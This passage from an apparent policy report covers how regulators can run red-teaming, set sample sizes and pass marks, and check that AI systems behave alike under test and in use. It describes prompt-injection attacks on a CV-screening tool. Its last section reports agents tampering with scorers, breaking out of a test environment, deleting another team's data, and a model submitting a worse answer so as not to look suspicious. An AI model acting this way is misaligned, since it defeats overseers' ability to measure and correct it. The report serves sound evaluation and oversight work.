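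Public competitions bring in far more people than a provider could hire. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models across 44 simulated deployments. Over 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week competition devoted to instructions hidden in material such as emails and web pages. In that competition, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%.

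The prize pools were $171,800 and $40,000, less than five dollars per successful attack in each competition. That excludes the cost of staff, software and running the models. Coverage is broad but uneven, because participants choose what to attack. Nobody can repeat a competition exactly, but organisers can save the successful attacks and replay them against other models, as both groups did. The saved attacks soon become outdated as developers improve their defences.

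For a single product like the CV tool, it is sensible to run a program first and then give experts the remaining time. A competition makes more sense for a general-purpose model that many products use.

### Why a count of findings is not a safety score

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, the number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. If the organisers had stopped after half the attempts, they would have counted about half as many successes. A count of findings therefore depends on the testers' effort as well as the product's weakness.

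Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded in 0.5% of attempts. At that rate, a team that made twenty attempts would most likely have found nothing and could have reported a clean result. Over about 12,000 attempts, participants succeeded against the model in 13 of 37 scenarios. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant model, succeeded in 8.5% of attempts and in all 37 scenarios. Both models date from 2025 and have successors.

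The testers' skill also affects the result. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed a ten-day contest in September 2025 with 217 active players and eleven challenges. About 98% of the players completed the introductory task, but only about 34% solved the last one. A provider that hired one of these players at random to attempt the last task would have had roughly a two-in-three chance of being told that the defence held.

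How an attack reaches the agent also matters. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that in the 2025 competition with 1.8 million attempts, the average success rate was 27.1% for attacks in third-party material and 5.7% for attacks that participants typed directly to the agent. CVs are third-party material, so a team that only typed into a chat window would probably underestimate the danger.

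Dividing successes by attempts partly corrects for differences in effort, but only if everyone counts attempts the same way. Participants in the competition on hidden instructions could see the model's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging. They submitted 67,634 attacks, so a provider with these results could truthfully report the same 8,648 successes as 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions.

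Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their success rates as measures of security in real use. A few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results, and attackers could see more of the agent's conversation than they normally would. Srivastava and colleagues add that a success rate applies only to a particular session and may not be reproducible. A regulator can compare two products fairly only if similar testers attack them in the same scenarios with the same effort.

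### Effort and stopping

Regulators can set the required effort in hours, attempts or money, but a provider can get round any one of these alone. A trainee may work the hours, a program may generate the attempts by making trivial changes to one prompt, and the money may go to an expensive firm that does very little. A requirement is harder to evade if it combines a minimum number of hours by people with specified experience and a minimum number of substantially different attempts. The Japan AI Safety Institute asks teams to define a successful attack and decide the number of repetitions themselves. It also acknowledges that the failure of every attack does not guarantee safety.

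The plan needs a rule for interrupting the exercise when it causes damage, for instance if a test file crashes the service for paying customers. Under the Japanese guide, the team agrees on these criteria beforehand. The plan also needs a separate rule for when the work is finished, and I would be wary of one that lets the provider decide this during the exercise.

The simplest stopping rule is for the team to spend the full planned effort whatever it finds. A team that stops at its first success may miss worse flaws, and one that stops when it "no longer expects to find anything" may only have run out of ideas. If the provider fixes a flaw during the exercise, the team should log later attempts separately, because they test a different version of the product.

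### Severity, report, repair and retest

A severity scale keeps trivial and grave findings apart. For the CV tool, a regulator could use three grades:

- **Critical:** an outsider can obtain other applicants' data, or can reliably get a weak CV into the top twenty.
- **Serious:** the attack gets a CV into the top twenty only occasionally, or needs inside knowledge.
- **Minor:** the CV changes rank, but the recruiter still reads the same twenty.

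The scale for grading findings has to be set before the attacks start, or the provider can grade each finding by how embarrassing it is. The scale should also reflect harm to applicants. Under the Japanese guide, companies consider AI safety together with business impact, such as lost sales and a falling share price. Business impact can miss harm to applicants, because the tool company may lose no money when an applicant loses an interview to someone who cheated.

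Under the guide, the attackers report the date, conditions and scenarios. For each successful attack, they give the exact input and response and explain why they judged it a success. They also record whether the system's operators noticed. The manager responsible for the product then writes the final report, which adds the business impact and possible improvements. A regulator should ask for both reports, because the manager has a release date to meet. The guide tells the team to share a critical flaw immediately rather than wait for either report.

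The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide recommends keeping all available logs from automated tools and passing manual attacks through a program that stores every input. These records include failed attacks, but the guide requires the report to give details only of successful ones. A testing duty should therefore require the complete log.

The guide is weakest on retesting. It recommends another exercise after repairs only "if necessary", and it has the red team disband once management approves the improvement plan, before the follow-up begins. A regulator can require the provider to keep the team available until the retest is over.

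The team should replay each successful attack several times, because an attack can fail by chance even on an unrepaired system. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same models, and many failed. The team also needs time to vary the attacks, since a filter may block only the exact wording in the report.

After the repair, somebody has to check whether it has caused new problems. For example, if the tool company starts rejecting every file that contains invisible text, it could shut out honest applicants who scanned their CVs, because scanned documents often carry an invisible layer of machine-readable text. Repeating the matched-pair evaluation would show whether the repair had also changed how the tool treats different groups.

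### Red-teaming for show

Majumdar and colleagues argue that red-teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" unless an organisation tracks the problems it finds, ranks them by risk, fixes them and verifies the fixes. Otherwise, a company can invite hackers for a weekend and announce that it has red-teamed its product without changing anything.

A fixed effort, a severity scale and a retest address much of this criticism because an outsider can check all three. The regulator can compare the hours and attempts in the log with those in the plan, see whether the grades follow the scale, and check that each serious finding was retested. These checks work well for detecting a lack of effort, but less well when a team works diligently on the wrong scope.

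Narrowing the scope is also the easiest way for a provider to protect itself. Suppose the tool company knows that its filter catches white text and limits the exercise to white text. The report will then describe hundreds of failed attacks, all of the same kind. A regulator can spot this by comparing the scenarios with the company's own risk assessment. If the assessment mentions scanned reference letters and the exercise included none, the company has to explain why.

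Omitted failed attacks are easier to notice. If a report lists only three successful attacks from two weeks' work, readers can't calculate a success rate or tell whether the team tried anything difficult. They can usually spot a missing retest from the dates and version numbers. If the report marks a flaw as "resolved" but the last logged attack came before the repair, nobody has tested the version on sale.

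### Effort for the CV tool

Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, ran an experiment close to the example. They had two models rank ten CVs for an IT support job, and added one of two short texts to a single CV. Neither text contained a new qualification. When all ten candidates were equally qualified, each text improved the CV's rank on DeepSeek-V3.2 in more than 85% of 100 rounds. On GPT-4o-mini, the first did so in 7.4% of rounds and the second in 59.7%. A team that had tried only the first text would have thought GPT-4o-mini fairly safe.

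The experiment counted any rise in rank as a success, even from ninth to eighth. For the CV tool, a rise matters only if it leads the recruiter to read the application. Counting any rise also includes those that happen by chance. A system that ordered ten CVs at random would move a given CV up from one run to the next 45% of the time. The 7.4% result suggests that chance played a much smaller part with GPT-4o-mini, but a regulator cannot assume the same of every tool.

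The two texts were also fixed, whereas a real attacker can learn from failure. A regulator could fill in the effort field as follows, with numbers that are only illustrative because the right ones depend on how rare a flaw the exercise has to catch:

| Whom the testers imitate | What they know | Minimum effort |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant using a trick from the internet | What the employer tells all applicants | 200 different CVs, one attempt each |
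| A recruitment agency that practises | The CV's rank after each attempt | Four testers, 40 hours and 250 different attempts each |
| An insider at the tool company | The rank, instructions, scoring scheme and filters | Two testers, 20 hours and 100 different attempts each |

Each attempt places one altered CV in a fixed pile of four hundred applications. The unaltered CV must have stayed outside the top twenty in ten runs. An attempt succeeds if the altered version reaches the top twenty with no new qualification. The testers then repeat each success ten times and report how often it works, which exposes flukes and helps them grade its severity. They report the success rate per attempt and the share of testers who succeeded at least once, separately for each row of the table.

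A smaller set of runs should include several altered CVs in the same pile. Baxi and colleagues found that the advantage shrank as more candidates added such text, and on DeepSeek-V3.2 it came close to zero once about 80% had done so. Testing one altered CV at a time is therefore harsher, and it matches a vacancy where one applicant cheats and takes an honest applicant's place.

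## Setting sample sizes and pass marks

The effort table for the CV tool asked testers to try tricks from the internet on 200 different CVs, one attempt each. Even if none of the 200 reaches the top twenty, the provider can't conclude that the tricks don't work, because tricks that work once in every hundred attempts would still fail 200 times in a row about 13% of the time. A regulator who writes a pass mark has to decide how large a chance of such a misleading result to tolerate, and the number of trials follows from that decision.

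### What a clean result proves

Let p be the true failure rate (here, the share of attempts in which a trick beats the tool) and n the number of trials. If the trials are independent, so that the result of one is no help in predicting the next, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n

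The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 200 clean trials the upper limit is 1.5%. To show a rate below 1%, the provider needs 299 clean trials, the smallest n for which 0.99^n is no more than 0.05.

Drug-safety specialists call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes it as the method regulators require when nobody in a trial had a given side effect. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to AI. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a thousand takes 2,995 trials without a failure, and one in ten thousand takes almost 30,000. The eight public benchmarks Kaur examined have between 250 and 2,100 items. Most are big enough to rule out a 1% failure rate, but none can rule out 0.1%. Kaur thinks regulators should stop asking for bigger benchmarks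 for rare but catastrophic harms and ask for other kinds of evidence, and this seems right.

A 95% limit means that a system at the limit would pass one time in twenty, not that the system is 95% likely to be safe. Whether one in twenty is acceptable depends on how bad a mistake would be, and Kaur shows how to work backwards from that. If a regulator thinks a system is as likely to be unacceptable as acceptable, and regards a wrongful release as a hundred times worse than a needless delay, a clean result must be a hundred times as likely from an acceptable system as from an unacceptable one. If "unacceptable" means a 1% failure rate and "acceptable" means 0.5%, that takes 915 clean trials.

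### What the test costs a good provider

The 299-trial test protects applicants well, but providers can fail it even when their tools meet the standard. A tool with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, has a 0.995^299, or about 22%, chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. The regulator would therefore reject it nearly four times out of five.

Statisticians call this the producer's risk, and the chance of accepting a bad product the consumer's risk. Factories have handled both for decades by testing more items and permitting a few defects. Each plan in this table gives a tool with a true failure rate of 1% no more than a 5% chance of passing:

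| Trials | Failures permitted | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% | At 0.5% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 1,568 | 9 | 5% | 74% | over 99% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 3.5% | 92% | over 99% |

The last plan passes fewer bad tools and far more good ones than the first, but it needs ten times as many trials. The extra trials are a large burden only if experts, rather than a program, run them. Permitting failures can look like tolerating harm, so a regulator may have to explain in public why twenty failures in 3,000 trials are stronger evidence than none in 299.

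To design such a plan, the regulator needs two rates, one that should pass and one that should fail. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan* describes the first as the baseline for the producer's quality and the second as the consumer's protection against poor quality. Truett (2013), in *Using Operating Characteristic (OC) Curves to Balance Cost and Risk*, a guide for American defence testers, criticises the common practice of setting only one rate, because the two risks then add up to 100% and reducing one increases the other. In Truett's example, the product is required to fail at most 10% of the time, and the plan permits one failure in 50 trials. A product that fails 5% of the time has only a 28% chance of passing.

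The closer the two rates are, the more trials the test needs, as *CORE-RL* (2026) also found when certifying automated control policies. For the better tool to pass nine times out of ten, separating 0.5% from 1% takes about 3,000 trials, and separating 0.8% from 1% takes about 19,000.

The rule must also name the statistical method. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes using Hoeffding's inequality to certify AI systems against a maximum failure probability set by the regulator. This formula is safe but very cautious, and the paper concedes that developers might have to retrain or abandon systems that are good enough. At 95% confidence, with a 1% limit and no failures, it requires almost 15,000 trials, while the exact calculation requires 299. A law that required "95% confidence" without naming a method would leave it unclear which number applied.

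Some bad systems will pass under any method, and the paper is right that the law has to allow for this openly. The law also has to limit retries. A tool with a 1% failure rate has about a 40% chance of passing the 299-trial test at least once in ten attempts, so a failed test has to count even if the tool later passes.

### Repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt can understate the risk when attackers can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

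When targets differ in difficulty, repeated attempts at one target are not independent, and the chance of success grows much more slowly than the simple formula predicts. Suppose hidden instructions work 10% of the time in one vacancy out of ten, because of the way the employer wrote the job description, and never work in the others. The average success rate is still 1%. A recruitment agency that makes a hundred attempts, each at a different vacancy, still has the 63% chance of at least one success. An applicant who makes a hundred attempts at one vacancy has only about a 10% chance, because the instructions never work in nine vacancies out of ten. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) derives both cases for language models in general.

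A regulator can derive the pass mark from the number of attempts an attacker might make and the acceptable chance that any of them succeeds. For an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts, keeping that chance to 5% requires a success rate of about 0.05% per attempt. Showing that the rate is this low takes around 5,800 trials with no successful attack, nearly twenty times as many as for a 1% rate.

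### Related test items

The formulas assume that trials are independent, but test items often aren't. For example, testers may write 30 templates and produce ten variations of each. If the tool resists one variation, it will probably resist the other nine, so testing those nine adds little evidence.

The usual correction divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per template and ρ measures how alike the results within a template are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 300 prompts, ten per template and a ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 prompts carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. A clean result then shows a failure rate below about 5%, not 1%. Kaur cautions that the correction is an approximation and recommends models that handle the dependence directly. If every item passes, testers cannot estimate ρ from the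 data and have to take it from an earlier test that produced failures.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that the effect was large in real results from Anthropic's models. In DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, allowing for the grouping tripled the margin of error, which is equivalent to losing about nine-tenths of the questions. In a mathematics test that repeats each question in several languages, the margin nearly doubled. A provider that translated the same test CVs into ten languages would face the same problem.

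Asking the same question several times doesn't increase the number of questions tested either, but it does make the verdict on each one more reliable. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict from a single answer by one small model differed from the majority verdict of twenty answers on about 7.5% of prompts. Using three answers cut this to about 5%. But a report has to count prompts and answers separately. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which lists four harmful cases among 328 prompts, with five answers to each. The card doesn't include the number of harmful answers among the 1,640, so nobody can calculate how often a user would have received one.

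Company reports that give a rate of zero also leave unclear what counts as a trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined several. In one, Anthropic counted tasks, with thirty attempts at each. In a report on Google's Gemini, the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30 depending on the challenge. Neither count can be used directly as n in the 3/n formula. A "0%" given without any counts is worse, because two failures in 500 also round to 0%.

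The correction is large for red-teaming. Kaur argues that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each informed by the last, has carried out one trial. On that view, the four testers who imitate a recruitment agency in the CV exercise provide only four trials, even though they make a thousand attempts. If all four fail, the upper limit on the share of such testers who would succeed is 53%.

### Errors by the grader

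When a model marks the answers, the observed failure rate mixes the system's failures with the grader's mistakes. The grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures it catches, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers it correctly leaves alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the relationship:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

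Rearranging gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98% marks 3% of answers as failures, the true failure rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1%. In a thousand answers, the grader flags about ten of the eleven real failures and about twenty acceptable answers, so about two-thirds of the reported failures are false positives.

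*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with sensitivity and specificity estimated from a set of human-labelled answers. At low failure rates, the result depends heavily on that set. In the example, the corrected rate is zero if the specificity is really 97% and 2.2% if it is 99%. A provider that checked its grader on 100 acceptable answers and found two mistakes couldn't tell which specificity was right. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because its denominator approaches zero.

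This can happen with good graders too. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. If a grader with those figures flagged 3% of answers, the corrected failure rate would be slightly below zero, because false alarms alone could account for all the flags.

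For a low pass mark, it is better to have people read every flagged answer. In the example, that means reading 30 answers in a thousand, and it removes the false alarms. The grader's missed failures still weaken a clean result. If it catches only half of the real failures, 299 answers without a flag show a failure rate below 2% rather than 1%.

### China's numerical rule

China has written numbers of this kind into a standard for generative AI services offered to the public. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee, told providers to test against them and submit the results when they registered a service. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) and took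 effect on 1 November 2025. The main numbers for a model's output are the same in both:

| Test | Question bank | Random sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated content | At least 2,000 questions | At least 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

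The 31 risks include incitement to subvert state power, breaches of privacy and business ethics, and discrimination by sex, age or health. People mark one sample of 1,000 answers, and software marks another. The provider updates the banks at least once a month. In the 2025 standard, only the 90% mark is in the main text, while the sample sizes and refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods.

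The two refusal tests work well together because a model that refused everything would pass the first but fail the second. A provider therefore can't pass both by making its product useless.

A service can meet the 90% mark without showing that its true failure rate is below 10%. With exactly 900 good answers out of 1,000, the observed failure rate is 10% and the 95% upper limit is about 11.7%. A service with a true rate of exactly 10% passes about half the time, and one with a rate of 11% passes about one time in six. For a pass to show a rate below 10% with 95% confidence, the standard would have to allow only about 84 failures instead of 100. The refusal samples are smaller, so the gap between the observed rate and the upper limit is wider. A service with 15 wrong answers out of 300 meets the 5% mark, but the upper limit is 7.6%.

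The total also doesn't show how a service performs on each risk. The bank must contain at least 50 questions on each type of discrimination, so a random half of a 2,000-question bank may contain about 25 on each type. A service could give a discriminatory answer to every question on sex, age, occupation and health, about 100 in all, and still score around 90% if its other answers were acceptable. The standard weights every failure equally, so a slur counts the same as a breach of business ethics.

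A pass also doesn't show how often users get bad answers. NIST's *New Report*, on its February 2026 publication AI 800-3, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which is more uncertain. A random sample of 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 is good evidence about the bank, but the provider builds the bank, and users' questions don't come from it. The minimum numbers for each risk add up to only 1,130 questions, so the provider can choose the subjects of the other 870.

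### Where an acceptable level comes from

Statistics can show whether a system meets a pass mark, but someone has to choose the mark. The Chinese standard sets an absolute rate. This is the simplest rule to check, and it makes most sense when the regulator can estimate how much harm a given rate represents. For example, if employers run five million applications a year through CV tools, a wrongful rejection rate of 0.1% means 5,000 applications wrongly rejected.

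An absolute rate works badly when some failures would happen anyway. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, planned for 1,250 patients. If none had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the rate below 2.4 in 1,000. But the researchers expected a few cases among emergency patients whatever drug they received, so they added a control group.

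The equivalent for AI is a rule that the system must be no worse than current practice, which for the CV tool means recruiters reading the same applications. Such a rule needs a margin, because no test can prove that two rates are identical. It also needs more data than a fixed limit does. Kaur calculates that detecting a halving of a 1% failure rate takes about 3,700 prompts for each of the two systems, compared with 299 to show that one system's rate is below 1%. Another drawback is that the rule would allow the tool to discriminate as much as recruiters already do.

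Comparing a new tool with one already on the market is cheaper, because a program can run the same test on both. But quality can decline gradually if each new tool is allowed to be slightly worse than the last. With an allowance of half a percentage point, the eleventh tool can be five points worse than the first without any of them failing. The regulator can prevent this by comparing every tool with the same fixed reference.

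The last option is to let the provider propose a level and justify it, which is roughly what a draft European standard does. This suits unusual products, for which a regulator has no basis for setting a number. However, it also gives the provider an incentive to choose a level its product already meets. Requiring the proposal before testing starts prevents the provider from setting the level to match the test results, but a provider usually has a fair idea beforehand of how its product will perform.

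### Fixed numbers and their critics

With a fixed number, outsiders can compare two products and regulators can prove a breach. If a provider had to refuse 95% of the listed questions and its log shows 91%, it has little room to dispute the breach. If the duty is to reach an "appropriate" rate, experts can disagree about what that means, and larger companies can usually afford to hire more experts.

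Critics object that the numbers go out of date, and China's case supports them. Models improved greatly between February 2024 and November 2025, but the marks of 90%, 95% and 5% stayed the same. A mark that was demanding at the start of that period may have been trivial by the end, and providers have little reason to do better than the law requires.

The other objection is that providers will train for the test. The 2025 Chinese standard almost encourages this. It suggests that providers build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then test again, but it doesn't require those questions to differ from the ones in the assessment bank. A model could learn to give acceptable answers to the 2,000 questions it will be tested on and still fail when a user phrases one differently.

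The obvious remedy is to withhold the questions. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes an American programme, announced on 27 July 2026, that tests models on data their developers can't see. Keeping test CVs private in the same way costs money, because somebody independent has to write, guard and replace them, but it makes a public number much harder to game.

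Neither objection is a good reason to leave the pass mark unspecified. The legislature can fix the parts that don't go out of date, such as the confidence level, the statistical method and the rule on retries, and let the regulator revise the rate every year. TC260's 2024 document also had a useful provision, missing from the 2025 standard, that let a provider depart from a requirement if it explained why and proved that its own measures were equally safe. With such a provision, the pass mark works as a default.

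### Pass marks for the CV tool

In the hypothetical test of unequal treatment, only the man's version reached the top twenty in 45 of the 600 matched pairs, and only the woman's did in 25, a gap of 3.3 percentage points in favour of men's names. Miller recommends analysing such data pair by pair, which here gives a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of 1.4 points, against 2.8 if testers ignore the pairing. The 90% confidence interval for the true gap, which leaves out 5% at each end, is about 1.0 to 5.6 points.

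Suppose the pass mark requires this whole range to lie within three points of zero. The tool fails, as it should. But with 600 pairs, a tool that treated men and women identically would pass only about 39% of the time, because the range would be too wide. It would need about 1,400 pairs to pass 90% of the time. Testing four traits makes passing harder, since a fair tool with a 90% chance on each has only a 66% chance of passing all four. With 2,000 pairs per trait, that chance rises above 90%.

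The pass mark field could then look like this. The rates are illustrative, and a regulator would have to defend its own:

| Risk | Size of the test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal treatment | 2,000 matched pairs for each protected trait, built from different CVs | The range for the true gap lies wholly within three percentage points of zero |
| An applicant using a trick from the internet | 3,000 altered CVs, one attempt each | No more than 20 reach the top twenty, and none does so in five or more of its ten replays |
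| A practised agency or an insider | The hours and attempts in the effort table | No critical finding remains after repair and retest |

The three-point margin allows for measurement error and does not permit discrimination. If the range lies entirely on one side of zero, as in the example, the test has found a difference, and the provider should have to find the cause even if the gap is small enough to pass. The same applies to a gap that appears in only one type of job. Testers should follow it up with a full set of pairs for that type of job.

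For tricks from the internet, 3,000 attempts replace the 200 in the effort table, which were too few to show a rate below 1%. Under the new plan, a tool with a 0.5% rate passes 92% of the time and a tool with a 1% rate passes 3.5% of the time, provided the attempts are close to independent. Attempts that all repeat the same white-text sentence would not be independent, so the testers need many different tricks and should report the results for each. The limit on replays defines "reliably" in the severity scale and stops a provider from passing when a single trick works every time.

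Experts who practise against the tool provide too few independent trials for a meaningful success rate, so their pass mark depends on the severity of what they find. To support a clean result, Kaur suggests measuring how often a red team succeeds against a system that is known to be unsafe. If a team beats 90% of unsafe tools and 10% of safe ones, its failure to beat the CV tool is nine times as likely if the tool is safe as if it is unsafe. If the team also beats 85% of safe tools, failure is only one and a half times as likely, and the result is close to worthless. After the main exercise, the regulator can give the same testers a copy of the tool with a filter secretly removed. If they can't beat that copy either, their clean report on the real product should not count as a pass.

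## Checking that a model behaves under test as it does in use

All these sample sizes and pass marks are valid only if the CV tool treats a test file the way it treats a real application. Product testing has always relied on this kind of assumption. A laboratory that heats and drops ten kettles can draw conclusions about the ten thousand in the shops, because a kettle reacts to heat and impact but not to being in a laboratory. If a product behaves differently in use, testing more items makes the result more precise but does not correct the error.

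With AI, the assumption that a model behaves under test as it does in use can fail in several ways. The model may have seen the test questions in training, or the provider may have tuned the product to a test it knew was coming. The model may get a high score by cheating. It may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

### The emissions precedent

Car regulators have already dealt with a product that behaved differently under test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and how long the engine had been running. The cars used their full emissions controls during the test and cut them back on the road, where they gave off up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would not have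 revealed the discrepancy, which researchers at West Virginia University had found by driving cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment attached.

The EPA then told manufacturers that it would also test cars under conditions outside the published procedure. The EU was already planning on-road tests, and made them compulsory for new models from 2017. It also required manufacturers to declare any software strategy that changes the emissions controls, and later made national authorities check cars already on sale.

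Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat emissions tests. An AI model can learn in training to behave differently under test without anyone planning it, so a ban on deliberate cheating wouldn't be enough. A provider could honestly deny knowing about the behaviour.

### Leaked questions and tuned products

Contamination can also happen during a test, when a model that searches the web finds the answers. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes this problem with BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find online. Answers leak through academic papers, blog posts and discussions on code-sharing sites, and then appear in the model's search results. In some cases Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers, which keeping the questions out of the training data would not have prevented.

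A provider that knows the test method can tune its product to the test even if nothing leaks. Suppose the CV tool's provider knows that the regulator swaps names, and trains the tool on thousands of name-swapped CVs until the gap disappears. Applicants benefit if the tool now ignores sex. But it may have learned to ignore only first names, and still mark down a CV that mentions a women's football team. It would then genuinely pass the matched-pair test while still putting women at a disadvantage.

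### Cheating on the task

NIST links cheating to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Unless developers design the training tasks carefully, the model can settle on an unintended solution that also earns a high reward. Researchers call this reward hacking. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), agents write in the answers that an automated check expects or tamper with the check itself, sometimes despite instructions not to. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

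The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It tested 20 models on 25 scenarios across 11 environments and ran each variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, one agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

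OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance. But each figure is a mean across the 25 scenarios, so an agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others would also score 0.8%. The figures also can't show whether an agent that rarely cheats in these scenarios would be as honest in ordinary work.

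One reason a model may behave differently in use is that real tasks may be harder than the test tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that offered tempting shortcuts. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. Simple changes to secure the test environment cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed just as many tasks. Regulators should therefore require a secure environment for tests of ability, but a test of whether an agent cheats needs some loopholes left open so that cheating can be measured.

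A model that cheats can also lower its own score to avoid detection. An Anthropic system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model) describes a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". If a model did this in a test for dangerous abilities, the result would understate the danger.

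### Recognising a test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release in November 2026. In one test, the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from such testing that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

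The 96% figure doesn't show that suspecting a test changed the model's behaviour. It also needs to be compared with the rate in ordinary use. If the model suspected a test just as often when working for real customers, its suspicion would not distinguish testing from use, and its test results might still be a good guide to how it behaves in use.

Anthropic's own assessment comes closer to measuring an effect. In an automated audit of the model's behaviour, an investigator reviewed each transcript with tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These figures appear in the model's system card. *Anthropic should measure the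 effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the card for estimating neither the size nor the direction of the effect. The criticism is fair, because a model that added a cautious remark and one that abandoned a plan to steal a password might both score 6.

Anthropic rates the model's misalignment risk (the risk that it acts against its developer's intentions) as low. Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card. Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation that models might recognise evaluations more often than the company believed.

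Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, directly compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations with how they handled comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, the opposite of the Volkswagen pattern. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated the evaluation's purpose. In a further experiment, telling an agent that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions.

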